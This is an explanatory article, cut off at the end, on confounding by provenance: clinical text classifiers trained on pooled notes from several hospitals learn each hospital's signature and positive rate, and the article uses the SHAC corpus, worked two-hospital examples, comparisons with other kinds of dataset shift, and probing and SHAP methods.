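# Confounding by provenance in clinical language models trained on notes from several hospitals

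## Why hospitals pool clinical notes, and how a text classifier learns from them

Clinical language models use the free text in patients' records to predict facts about patients, such as whether they smoke or whether their cancer has spread. Developers often train them on notes from several hospitals, because one hospital rarely has enough labelled text. The hospitals' notes differ in wording and layout, and the condition being predicted is usually more common in one hospital's notes than in another's. A model trained on the pooled notes can learn to recognise which hospital a note came from and use that to predict the condition. Researchers call this confounding by provenance, and it does harm when the condition's rates at the hospitals change between training and use.

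### Notes, labels and classifiers

Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, reviewed 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. They define a clinical note as the narrative that a doctor, nurse or other provider writes about an encounter with a patient, covering symptoms, history, tests, diagnosis and plan. They distinguish it from pathology and radiology reports, which are more formal and standardised. Clinicians write notes in fragments, with private abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and their habits vary from one hospital to the next.

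A text classifier sorts such notes into categories. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one that Savage and colleagues trained. Two physicians labelled hospital notes as showing active bleeding or not, and the team trained a language model to do the same, so that software could alert doctors to patients who should get treatment against blood clots. The outcome here, written Y, is bleeding. A note with the outcome is positive (Y = 1), any other note is negative (Y = 0), and the share of positive notes in a collection is its positive rate.

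Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier in use. It takes a list of numbers that stand for the text, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight β, adds them up and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Training finds the weights that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels. It can give weight to any feature that correlates with the label in the training notes, even one a clinician would consider irrelevant.

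### Turning text into numbers

The word-presence vector, or binary unigram vector, is the oldest of the representations relevant here. It has one position for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the note and 0 if it does not. It doesn't record word counts or word order, so "Denies alcohol, uses cocaine" and "denies cocaine, uses alcohol" get the same vector, though only the first should count as drug use. Its advantage is that each of the classifier's weights corresponds to a single word, which anyone can look up.

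A sentence embedding is a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole passage. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, uses Sentence-BERT, a network trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. The version in the thesis represents each document with 384 numbers. "Homeless" and "undomiciled" have unrelated positions in a word-presence vector but should be close together in an embedding, and one word can get different numbers in different contexts. Only the logistic regression that uses the embeddings learns from the clinical labels, while the network stays unchanged.

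Fine-tuning also changes weights inside the language model. The developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text, adds a classifying layer, and continues training on labelled notes. The model's representation of a note can then shift towards whatever helps predict the label. Ding fine-tunes RoBERTa, a refinement of the 2018 language model BERT, and the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. Ding is concerned that models with so many parameters may also learn the source of a text.

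### Scoring a classifier

Developers split their labelled notes into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they use only to score it. Deployment data are the notes the model processes once a hospital starts using it, and they usually have no labels. Kayira and colleagues found that researchers generally made the split at random, with three exceptions. A random split gives the test notes roughly the same mix of sources and outcomes as the training notes, so the test score cannot show how well the model performs when that mix changes.

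Suppose a test set holds ten notes, four of them positive. The classifier scores each note, and the order from highest score to lowest is positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, positive, negative, negative, negative. If the hospital flags the top four, three of the flags are right. Precision, the share of flagged notes that are positive, is 3/4. Recall, the share of positive notes that are flagged, is also 3/4. The hospital has to flag seven notes to catch the last positive one, which raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 4/7.

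A precision-recall curve plots this trade-off for every cut-off, and AUPRC is the area under it. The area is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each positive note, which here gives (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the positive rate, here 0.4. Ding prefers AUPRC to the more familiar area under the receiver operating characteristic curve because AUPRC discriminates better when positives are rare.

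However, AUPRC depends on the test set's overall positive rate. Adding a second copy of every negative note to the example, with the same scores, lowers the positive rate from 40% to 25% and AUPRC to 0.75, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. Two AUPRC figures are therefore hard to compare unless their test sets have similar overall positive rates.

### Why one hospital's notes are not enough

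Hospitals have plenty of text, but little of it is labeled. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* (Spasic and Nenadic, 2020) reviewed 110 studies and found that most datasets contained hundreds or thousands of documents, even where far more were available. One team used 562 documents out of 2.5 million. Annotation is slow and often needs medical expertise, privacy constraints make it hard to outsource, and labels made for one task can seldom be reused for another.

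Kayira and colleagues' newer review of cancer notes had similar findings. Of its 226 studies, 181 used human-labelled data, and the median training set had 838 documents. The text came from a single institution in 161 studies and from several institutions within one country in another 62. No study used text from more than one country. Only 21 tested their system on an outside collection. Kayira and colleagues deliberately limited the review to work from before generative models came into wide use. Those models need far less task-specific training, which may weaken the case for pooling training labels, but developers still need labelled notes to test them.

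The other reason to pool is that models trained at one institution often perform worse at another. Spasic and Nenadic cite five studies when they describe significant drops in performance for such models. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at a move between institutions in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*. They had fine-tuned BERT-type models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to classify the patient as free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify from the note. The others were to extract the words giving the seizure frequency or the date of the last seizure.

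The team then ran the models, with no further training, on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Agreement with a human reader on the classification task fell by 0.12. Extraction scores fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89 for seizure frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for the last seizure. The Michigan notes had no labels, so one of the researchers judged the models' output directly, and the team ran the models once instead of five times as in its Pennsylvania tests. The team also had to rewrite the step that finds the relevant passage, because some Michigan notes lacked the expected section headings.

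Moving between departments reduced performance more than moving between hospitals. Within Pennsylvania, classification agreement fell by 0.17 when Xie and colleagues switched from notes by epilepsy specialists to notes by other neurologists, and by a further 0.12 for notes by doctors outside neurology. Whether the model classified a Pennsylvania note correctly depended more on how closely the surrounding text resembled the training notes than on the sentence containing the answer. For extraction, the sentence containing the answer mattered more. This difference may explain why classification is more sensitive to changes in the surrounding text, though the team did not repeat the analysis at Michigan.

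In the same experiment, when a note contained a seizure frequency, the models were worse at extracting it from notes written outside neurology than from the specialists' notes. Their overall scores still went up on the notes from outside neurology, because only 7% of those notes contained a seizure frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models were good at recognising when there was none.

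### What pooling looks like

The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of notes. Xie and colleagues cite one earlier comparison in which models trained on reports from four hospitals did better than models trained on reports from only one, and another in which mixing medical specialties also improved performance.

The simplest form of pooling is to merge notes from several hospitals into one training set, but notes from a single hospital can form the same kind of mixture. Ding describes earlier work by Howell and colleagues, who merged different types of notes from different services of one institution to detect documented conversations about a patient's goals of care. A psychiatric note and a discharge summary can differ in style as much as notes from two hospitals do.

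Teams also supplement a small clinical collection with an outside corpus. Guo and colleagues did this to detect dementia from speech transcripts, another case that Ding lists as prone to confounding by provenance. The extra data does not always help much. Microsoft's winning entry in a 2022 competition on social-history notes used its own additional labelled data, but the company later found that this data had made little difference.

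When privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing notes, they can use federated training. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. Xie and colleagues took a related approach, running their finished models inside Michigan without moving any text. Federated training protects the notes, but the combined model still learns from hospitals with different wording and different positive rates, so there is no reason to expect that keeping the text on site removes the confounding.

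### The running example: SHAC

Much of the research on confounding by provenance uses the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC). A social history is the part of a note that covers drinking, smoking, drugs, work and housing. Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen (2020), in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, built the corpus from two sources. They took emergency, admission, progress and discharge notes written at the University of Washington and Harborview medical centres between 2008 and 2019. They also took notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but used only discharge summaries, written between 2001 and 2012. The two sources therefore differ in city, period, type of note and type of patient.

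The released version has 4,405 sections, 2,528 from Washington and 1,877 from MIMIC-III. It is still a standard test. For example, *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) applies newer models to it.

Four medical students labelled the sections, and an algorithm chose most of the training sections by active learning. A provisional classifier, trained on the sections labelled so far, predicts the labels of the unread ones. The algorithm then picks a varied batch of sections with the least certain predictions, the students label them, and the cycle repeats. Descriptions of social risks tend to be harder to classify than "denies drug use", so the method selects more of the riskier histories. Positive drug use was 151% more frequent in the sections chosen this way than in random ones. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023) report in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task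 on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* that the algorithm chose 79% of the Washington training sections and 71% of the training sections overall, which implies about 60% for MIMIC-III. The development and test portions are random samples.

Ding merged all these portions and reduced the detailed labels to whether a section documents current or past drug use. This is true of 41.1% of the Washington sections and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III sections. Ding chose this outcome because it differed more between the sources than any other in the corpus. The rate across the whole pool is 32%, so someone who knew only a section's origin could guess better than someone who knew nothing about it.

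Ding attributes the gap to sampling rather than to a real difference in drug use between the two places. Active learning cannot be the main cause, because the gap also appears in the random test portion of the original corpus. Going by the counts that Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen report, the 376 MIMIC-III sections in that portion contain roughly 39 mentions of current or past drug use, and the 520 Washington sections roughly 207. These are not positive rates, since a section can hold several mentions. The choice of patients and note types is a likelier explanation, especially as Ding describes the Washington notes as those of chronic pain patients.

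The 2022 competition also gives an idea of how much pooling can help. Systems were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. The best system scored 0.901 when trained and tested on MIMIC-III, 0.774 when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on Washington notes, and 0.889 on Washington notes when the training data included notes from both sources. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner caution that the second test included the harder, actively chosen sections. On randomly drawn Washington notes, the leading teams scored only 0.04 to 0.07 below their MIMIC-III results, depending on the type of information. The improvement from 0.774 to 0.889 came from adding notes from the hospital that supplied the test, so it is weak evidence of how pooling would affect performance at a third hospital.

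### Two companion datasets

Ding repeats the experiments on two other pairs of sources. The cognitive-distortion set combines text messages from mental health patients to their clinicians with sentences from transcribed audio diaries by people who hear voices. Mental health specialists labelled the messages for distorted thinking patterns, such as catastrophizing, and annotators labelled the diaries using the same guideline.

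The hate-speech set tests whether the methods work outside medicine. It combines texts that annotators wrote to resemble real online hate with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Ding reports a positive rate of 12.2% for the Stormfront sentences, but the counts give 11.2%.

| Dataset and outcome | Source | Texts | Positive | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC, drug abuse | University of Washington | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
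| SHAC, drug abuse | MIMIC-III | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |
| Cognitive distortion | Text messages | 7,354 | 2,109 | 28.7% |
| Cognitive distortion | Audio diaries, by sentence | 5,424 | 1,170 | 21.6% |
| Hate speech | Composed by annotators | 41,144 | 18,969 | 46.1% |
| Hate speech | Stormfront, by sentence | 10,703 | 1,196 | 11.2% |

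## What confounding by provenance is

A model can use a note's source to predict the outcome only if notes from different sources are written differently and the outcome is more common in one source than in another, as in SHAC. Using the source does no harm as long as each source's positive rate stays the same as in training. If the rates change, the model's predictions still reflect the old ones.

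### The definition and the diagram

The first formal definition came from Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They stated it for the two halves of SHAC, with X for the text and Y for the label:

P_UW(X, Y) ≠ P_MIMIC(X, Y)

They added that the same kind of difference exists between training and test data within each source. Strictly speaking this is too broad, because the inequality holds whenever two hospitals merely write differently. Later that year Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, used a narrower condition:

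P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z)

Confounding by provenance occurs when a model has learned to use source signatures to predict an outcome whose rate differed between the training sources. Provenance shift is a change between training and use in the positive rate within at least one source, Z. The confounding makes this shift harmful, but a model can be confounded in this way for years without any shift occurring.

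The general idea is older. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) aims to build classifiers that are robust to changes in the relation between the label and any outside variable Z. In provenance shift, Z is the source. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) separately arrived at nearly the same conditions in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. They write that a spurious correlation requires a factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and a link between factor and label that may not hold elsewhere. Their example is also a diagnosis classifier trained on notes from several hospitals. The classifier relies on formatting markers, which do not help distinguish between patients within any one hospital.

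Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, draw the problem as a fork:

X ← Z → Y

The arrow from source to text stands for a hospital's templates, abbreviations and habits. The arrow from source to label stands for whatever makes the outcome more or less common in that hospital's notes. Text and label are correlated because both depend on the source, even though no arrow joins them.

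The fork is best read as a picture of the source signature alone. Taken literally, it implies that a note has no information about the outcome beyond what it reveals about its origin, which can't be right for clinical notes. Feder and colleagues' diagram also has an arrow from the label to the text, because a physician's diagnosis shapes what the physician writes.

### Two hospitals whose rates reverse

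Suppose hospitals A and B contribute 400 notes each, and that 50% of A's notes and 10% of B's are positive for an outcome. At both hospitals, a clinical phrase appears in 60% of positive notes and 20% of negative ones, so finding it triples the odds of the outcome. The odds rise from 1 to 3 at A, a probability of 75%, and from 1/9 to 1/3 at B, a probability of 25%. A model that recognises the source and has learned both rates will give these probabilities, which are correct for the training data.

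A model that cannot tell the hospitals apart must start from the pooled rate of 30%. The phrase then raises the odds from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of about 56%, whichever hospital the note came from.

Now let the rates reverse, so that A's is 10% and B's is 50%, with nothing else different.

| Notes | Positive in training | Positive after the reversal | Estimate using the source | Estimate blind to the source |
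|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the phrase | 75% | 25% | 75% | 56% |
| A, without it | 33% | 5% | 33% | 18% |
| B, with the phrase | 25% | 75% | 25% | 56% |
| B, without it | 5% | 33% | 5% | 18% |

After the reversal, the model that uses the source gets both the probabilities and the ranking of the notes wrong. It ranks notes from A that lack the phrase higher than notes from B that contain it, although 5% of the former and 75% of the latter are positive. Suppose the hospitals flag every note with an estimated probability of at least 50%. In training, this model flags 160 notes, of which 120 are positive. After the reversal, it flags 96, of which 24 are positive, and misses all 200 positive notes at B. The source-blind model flags 256 notes, of which 144 are positive, both before and after the reversal.

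However, the source-blind model's 56% is too low for one hospital and too high for the other, whichever hospital has the higher rate. The model stays right on average only because the overall rate is 30% in both cases.

Real source signatures are seldom certain. For the part of the text that has no bearing on the outcome, Tan and colleagues split the prediction into two factors, here written as a sum over the sources:

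P(Y | signature) = Σ P(Y | Z) × P(Z | signature)

Suppose a header appears on 90% of A's notes and 10% of B's. A note with the header then has a 90% chance of coming from A, and the estimate based on the header alone is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%, or 46%. Without the header it is 14%. After the reversal, the correct figures are 14% with the header and 46% without it. The header still predicts the hospital equally well, but the estimates use the hospitals' old rates.

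The source matters less when the clinical evidence is strong. If the phrase multiplied the odds by 100 instead of 3, the estimates would be 99% at A and 92% at B, so a reversal would hardly matter.

Something like confounding by provenance may explain a mixed result from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on images from one hospital and then from two, using four public datasets and nine labels. They divided the test images into four groups, the positives and negatives from each hospital, and recorded accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered that accuracy in 43% of the comparisons, even though the test included images from the added hospital. The extra data nearly always helped the models detect an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see on an X-ray, but often hurt their detection of pneumonia, which is harder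 to see. The rates of both conditions differed considerably between hospitals.

Compton and colleagues point out that a model may not learn a correlation that is present in its training data. To test whether their models had, they separated the groups that a guess from the hospital alone would get right (A's positives and B's negatives in the example above) from those it would get wrong (A's negatives and B's positives). In 37 of the 47 comparisons in which the worst group did worse, the models gained on the first set of groups and lost on the second. That is good evidence that the models used the hospital in those cases, but it comes from images, and the proportion could be quite different for notes.

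### How it differs from other problems

Several better-known problems also make a model perform worse after training, and the remedies differ. Most have a defining equation, which Ding's thesis collects.

| Problem | What changes or goes wrong | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance shift | P(Y given Z) | The diagram linking source, text and label |
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
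| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Nothing in particular |
| Source component shift | P(Z) | P(X, Y given Z) |
| Class imbalance | P(Y) is lopsided | No change needed |
| Overfitting to one site | The model fits one source's quirks | No equation |
| Label leakage | An input derives from Y | No equation |

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common, but the probability of the label given each input stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of X-ray findings that become more frequent while the chance of pneumonia given a finding stays constant. Provenance shift changes the probability of the label given the input. A note from A that contains the phrase goes from a 75% chance of being positive to a 25% chance, even though its text is the same.

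Label shift is the reverse assumption, in which the disease becomes more common but looks the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak. (Tan and colleagues list P(Y | X) as the constant under label shift, but Lipton and colleagues and Ding both use P(X | Y), the standard choice.) The two-hospital example has no label shift, since the overall rate stays at 30%. Instead, each hospital's share of the positive notes changes. Hospital A wrote 200 of the 240 positive notes in training and writes 40 of the 240 afterwards, so its house style goes from usual to rare among positives.

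A correction designed for label shift can therefore give misleading results. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new overall rate from how many cases a fixed classifier flags, assuming it still flags the same share of positives and the same share of negatives. For the source-using model above, with its 50% cut-off, the method would estimate an overall rate of 11%.

Concept drift includes provenance shift, because P(Y | X) changes for any text that reveals its source. The usual worry with concept drift is that the evidence has changed its meaning, but here the phrase still triples the odds at both hospitals. Feder and colleagues give a contrasting example from product reviews, where "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They do not call that spurious, because the word bears directly on the reviewer's verdict.

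In the form of source component shift closest to this problem, the sources keep their rates of positive notes but contribute different shares of the notes. If A supplied 600 notes and B 200, at the original rates of 50% and 10%, the model that uses the source would still be exactly right. The source-blind model would still give notes with the phrase a 56% probability of being positive, although 67% of them now would be. Using the source therefore helps here but fails under provenance shift, so a hospital network needs to know which shift it faces.

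Class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than the other, and it doesn't require any change between training and use. Ding calls confounding by provenance a conditional version of class imbalance, since the labels are imbalanced within the sources. A pool of notes can be half positive overall and still be badly confounded, for instance if 80% of the notes are positive in one hospital and 20% in the other.

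Overfitting to one site is almost the opposite of confounding by provenance. Spasic and Nenadic warn that a complex model trained on text from very few institutions may fit their idiosyncrasies and miss the general pattern. But a model trained on a single site's notes has no difference in rates between sites to exploit. Adding a second hospital is the natural remedy for overfitting, but it also makes confounding by provenance possible.

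Label leakage in the strict sense occurs when predictors contain information derived from the target or causally downstream of it, the definition given in *Label leakage unmasked*. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a clear case, in which models predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that staff finalise only after discharge. A code for brain death predicts death in hospital very well, but it is not available when the prediction is needed. A hospital's note template is different, because it does not depend on the patient's outcome and is still available when the model is in use.

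Some authors use "leak" more loosely. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* applies it to any information present in training but absent in use. In one of its examples, a dataset combines sources of mostly positive cases with sources of mostly negative cases, and patient numbers are assigned source by source, so a low number suggests a positive case. This is a leak in the loose sense and also an extreme case of confounding by provenance.

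### Cases that test the definition

Notes from different hospitals can be written very differently without any confounding. Bhatt, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, studied 1,412 reports from three hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) means opening a narrowed heart artery, usually with a balloon or stent, and a complex case has at least one of six features, such as three or more stents. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, the median for two reports from different hospitals was 0.051. The median for two reports from the same hospital ranged from 0.083 to 0.389, depending on the hospital. Median report length ranged from 495 to 863 words across the hospitals.

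A classifier could probably learn to tell these hospitals apart, but that would barely help it find the complex cases, which made up 21.5%, 22.2% and 21.6% of PCI reports at the three sites. However, the share of all reports that involved any PCI differed between the hospitals. The same notes could therefore be safe to pool for one label and risky for another, so a team has to compare rates for each outcome it wants to predict.

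The Yale study also shows that uneven accuracy is weak evidence of confounding. Bhatt and colleagues gave each model written instructions and examples instead of training it on the reports, so the models could not learn the three hospitals' rates from labelled data. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, still classified 88.2% of complex cases correctly at one hospital but only 75.6% and 77.7% at the other two. Something other than learned hospital rates must explain most of that gap, perhaps how clearly each hospital documents the procedure.

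The definition covers any difference in rates, whether it comes from sampling, as it probably does in SHAC, or from a hospital seeing more of a disease because of its location or specialty, as in Feder and colleagues' example.

The reason the rates differ between sites affects how long they are likely to last. Tan and colleagues imagine a site that deliberately collects training notes likely to mention substance abuse, then runs the model on its ordinary patients. The rate falls on the first day of use, though no one's health has changed. In their other example, a model is trained to find conversations about patients' goals of care, using notes from palliative care specialists and from a random sample of emergency admissions. The palliative rate drops when that service starts screening everyone, and the other site's rate rises when it opens a wing for intensive care planning. A difference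 in disease between two regions could last much longer, though outbreaks and new referral patterns can change that too.

The definition is harder to apply to text that reveals the source and also bears on the outcome. In SHAC, a mention of long-term opioid treatment might suggest that a note came from Washington, with its chronic pain patients, and might also be relevant to drug misuse. It isn't clear how much of the weight a model gives that mention would count as confounding. Tan and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate the features that indicate the label from those associated with the source. The definition works best for features like headers and date formats, which no clinician would argue are relevant to the outcome.

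Federated training doesn't remove the confounding. If each hospital computes one update to the model per round and the coordinator averages the updates in proportion to the number of notes, the result is the same update that training on the merged notes would have produced. When hospitals train for many steps between rounds, the match is no longer exact, but using the source of a note can still lower the model's training loss. The coordinator also can't read the notes to look for text that identifies the hospital, although the hospitals could still report their positive rates.

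The definition also applies to more than two sources, but the size of the shift is then harder to express. With two hospitals and a yes-or-no outcome, a single number, the prevalence ratio, describes the gap between them. Ding gives a hypothetical table of four hospitals and three labels (no cancer, benign and malignant). The malignant share is 80% at hospitals A and B, 0% at C and 40% at D, or 44% overall when weighted by the number of notes. A model that recognised C could rule out malignancy from that alone. Telling A from B would not help it find malignant cases, but it would help with benign ones, which make up 10% of A's notes and none of B's.

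For such cases Ding suggests measuring the distance between the whole training table and the whole test table, possibly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which table comes first, so Ding offers the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence as an alternative. Nearly all the group's experiments have used two sources and a yes-or-no outcome. They also assume that someone recorded the source of each training note. Tan and colleagues note that a shift cannot be identified if the source is hidden and the data contain no proxy for it. A team that knows the hospital but not the department could easily be in that position.

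### When the source is legitimate evidence

One objection is that a model may be right to use the source. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of notes, and half of A's notes are positive but only a tenth of B's are. The hospital is then real evidence about the patient. If a note's text triples the odds of a positive label, the correct probability is 75% at A and 25% at B, but a model that ignores the hospital gives 56% for both. Doctors also take local rates into account when they interpret a test.

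The SHAC experiments partly support this. Ding and colleagues trained models on Washington notes with a positive rate of 50% and MIMIC-III notes with a rate of 20%, then varied the rates in the test notes. They compared an unadjusted model with one designed to rely less on the source. When the gap between the two rates was wider in testing than in training, and in the same direction, the unadjusted model scored 0.01 to 0.02 AUPRC higher. When positives were more common in the MIMIC-III test notes instead, it scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower with word-presence vectors and as much as 0.06 lower with sentence embeddings. The possible loss from using the source was therefore larger than the possible gain, though a hospital network with very stable rates might reasonably choose the unadjusted model.

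It would still be a poor way to use the information, because the old rates are spread through the model's weights and mixed with the clinical evidence, where nobody can look them up or replace them. A team that wants to use local rates can keep them separate by estimating how much the text changes the odds and multiplying that by the hospital's current odds. In the example, if the team learns that A's rate has fallen to 10%, it multiplies 3 by odds of 1/9 to get odds of 1/3, which is the correct 25%, without retraining the model. This requires a recent estimate of the rate, which means labelling some new notes, but a hospital at least knows which notes are its own.

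The objection is also much weaker when the gap in rates comes from sampling. SHAC's 41.1% is not the rate of drug use among Washington's patients in general, so it is not evidence about whether the next patient uses drugs.

If a hospital runs the model only on its own notes, the source also doesn't help it decide which patients to look at first. Compton and colleagues observe that the correlation has no predictive power within a single hospital. If every note carried the same signature, the signature would raise or lower all the scores together without changing their order. But if a header appears on 90% of A's notes, the other 10% will get lower scores for no clinical reason.

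### Whether "confounding" is the right word

In causal inference, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, which distorts estimates of how strongly one affects the other. Ding and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death, so any estimate of how the disease affects mortality has to account for age. Text classification does not involve a causal question like this, since nobody thinks that editing a note would change whether the patient uses drugs. Ding and colleagues call their diagram "non-causal", and Ding's thesis describes the framework as "not strictly causal". Feder and colleagues are careful to write that the hospital "acts like a confounder".

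The same doubt applies to the arrow from source to label, because moving a patient from Boston to Seattle would not give them a drug problem. Feder and colleagues avoid the issue by treating hospital and diagnosis as correlated, without claiming that either causes the other.

There is, however, a proper causal question about the model. Would its prediction change if the other hospital had written up the same patient with the same clinical facts? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant if changing irrelevant parts of the input leaves its predictions alone. For hospitals z and z′ the requirement is

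f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where X(z) is the note as hospital z would have written it and f is the model. In the two-hospital example, the source-using model misses this by 50 percentage points for a note with the phrase. Tan and colleagues show that a model which satisfies the requirement has the same average error however the rates within the sources change, provided the overall rate stays fixed. This is why the source-blind model was right about 144 of its 256 flags both times.

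Nobody has the same patient's note from both hospitals, so researchers test for statistical signs of invariance. The right test depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. If the diagnosis shapes the text, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the source among notes with the same label. If the label is a reaction to the text, as when a moderator judges a post, Feder and colleagues say that the predictions must be independent of the source altogether. SHAC arguably fits either case, because the patient's drug use influenced what the clinician wrote, but the label records what a medical student read.

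The two tests can give different results. In training, the source-blind model flags 60% of positive notes and 20% of negative notes at each hospital, so it passes the test that compares notes with the same label. But it flags 160 notes at A and 96 at B, because A has more positive notes, so it fails the test that ignores the label. Tan and colleagues use the test that compares notes with the same label in both situations. When the text determines the label, that choice requires extra assumptions, including that a patient's label would be the same whichever hospital the note came from.

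## How notes reveal their source, and cases where models relied on it

Confounding by provenance occurs only if a model can identify a note's source and uses it to predict the outcome. Researchers can test whether notes reveal their source by training a classifier to predict it, and such classifiers have usually done far better than chance. There is less evidence that models use the source, particularly for clinical notes, and some researchers have inferred that they do solely from the fact that the source can be identified.

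### What gives a note away

Section headings are an obvious sign of which hospital a note came from. The Michigan notes in the seizure experiment lacked headings that the Pennsylvania notes had. Headings can also vary within one hospital. In *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 656 operative notes, which surgeons dictate after an operation, from a single American hospital. Their software had to treat "operative details", "operative technique" and "procedure description" as names for the same section. It still failed to find a description of the operation in 26 notes, mostly because the heading was missing or badly formatted. A heading is strong evidence of a note's source when the hospital's record system inserts it automatically, because it then appears in nearly every note from that hospital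 and may appear in none from a hospital with a different system.

Templates also supply whole sentences, such as a stock statement that the family understands the risks and wants to go ahead. The templates that Cox and colleagues encountered changed considerably between 2016 and 2024, so a stock sentence can reveal when a surgeon dictated a note as well as where. If the outcome became more or less common over the same years, a model could use clues about when a note was dictated to predict the outcome.

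Abbreviations are harder to spot. Staff at one hospital may write "EtOH" while staff at another write "alcohol". The two terms mean the same thing to a clinician, but a classifier that uses word-presence vectors can give them different weights.

De-identification can leave marks in research notes that reveal their source. The curators of MIMIC-III replaced names, dates and places with placeholders in brackets and asterisks. Notes de-identified with different software won't have the same marks. The live notes that a hospital feeds into a finished model won't have them either, so whatever the model learned from the placeholders will be useless at best.

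A note's length can reveal its source even when its vocabulary doesn't. The three Yale hospitals' reports, for instance, differed widely in length, and a longer note produces more 1s in a word-presence vector. Transcription style can also reveal the source, since one service may write down every "um" and tag unintelligible passages while another does neither.

Departments and individual authors have writing habits too, and these can inflate a test score within one hospital. When Cox and colleagues trained their main classifier, they kept all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set, so that the way someone documented a particular patient could not raise its score. They had too few notes to do this for rarer distinctions. Their classifier for telling first cleft lip repairs from revisions got a perfect score, but they warn that this may be too high because notes by the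 same surgeon, or about the same patient, could have been in both sets.

### Detecting a signature

To test whether notes reveal their source, a team can replace each outcome label with the name of the hospital, train a classifier on some of the notes and test it on the rest. In SHAC, the baseline is 57.4%, the accuracy of always guessing Washington. Sections that document drug use are more likely to come from Washington, but guessing Washington for those sections and MIMIC-III for the rest raises accuracy only to 57.8%. A source classifier that scored much higher on SHAC would have to be using something other than the drug-use label.

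The same test works on a model that someone has already trained to predict the outcome. The team leaves that model unchanged, takes the list of numbers with which it represents each note, and trains a small classifier to predict the source from those numbers. Researchers call the small classifier a probe. If it succeeds, the model's representation contains the source, but the model's prediction may still ignore it. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, c for the clinical evidence and s for the source, and the model combined them as

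log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + β_c × c + β_s × s

A probe can recover the source s perfectly whatever the value of its coefficient β_s, but the model uses the source only if β_s differs from zero. Real representations have hundreds of numbers and spread information about the source over many of them, so nobody can look up β_s directly.

The other approach is to find out which words push the model's predictions up or down. With logistic regression on word-presence vectors, this means reading the weights. For neural networks, researchers often use SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the words, and the payoff is the model's output. SHAP compares the output with and without a given word, for every possible selection of the other words, and takes a weighted average of the differences:

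φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value for word i, n is the number of words, S runs over every selection that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are visible. Suppose a message reads "Okay, hopeless", and the model's output is 0 with both words hidden, −0.4 with only "okay" visible, +1.0 with only "hopeless" visible and +0.8 with both. Adding "okay" lowers the output by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is the average, −0.3. The value of "hopeless" is +1.1, and the two values add up to the full output of 0.8. The number of selections doubles with each extra word, so for longer texts the software approximates the average.

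A high SHAP value is evidence that the model uses a word, but a person still has to judge whether the word reveals the note's source, carries clinical information, or does both.

### Two early cases: goals of care and dementia

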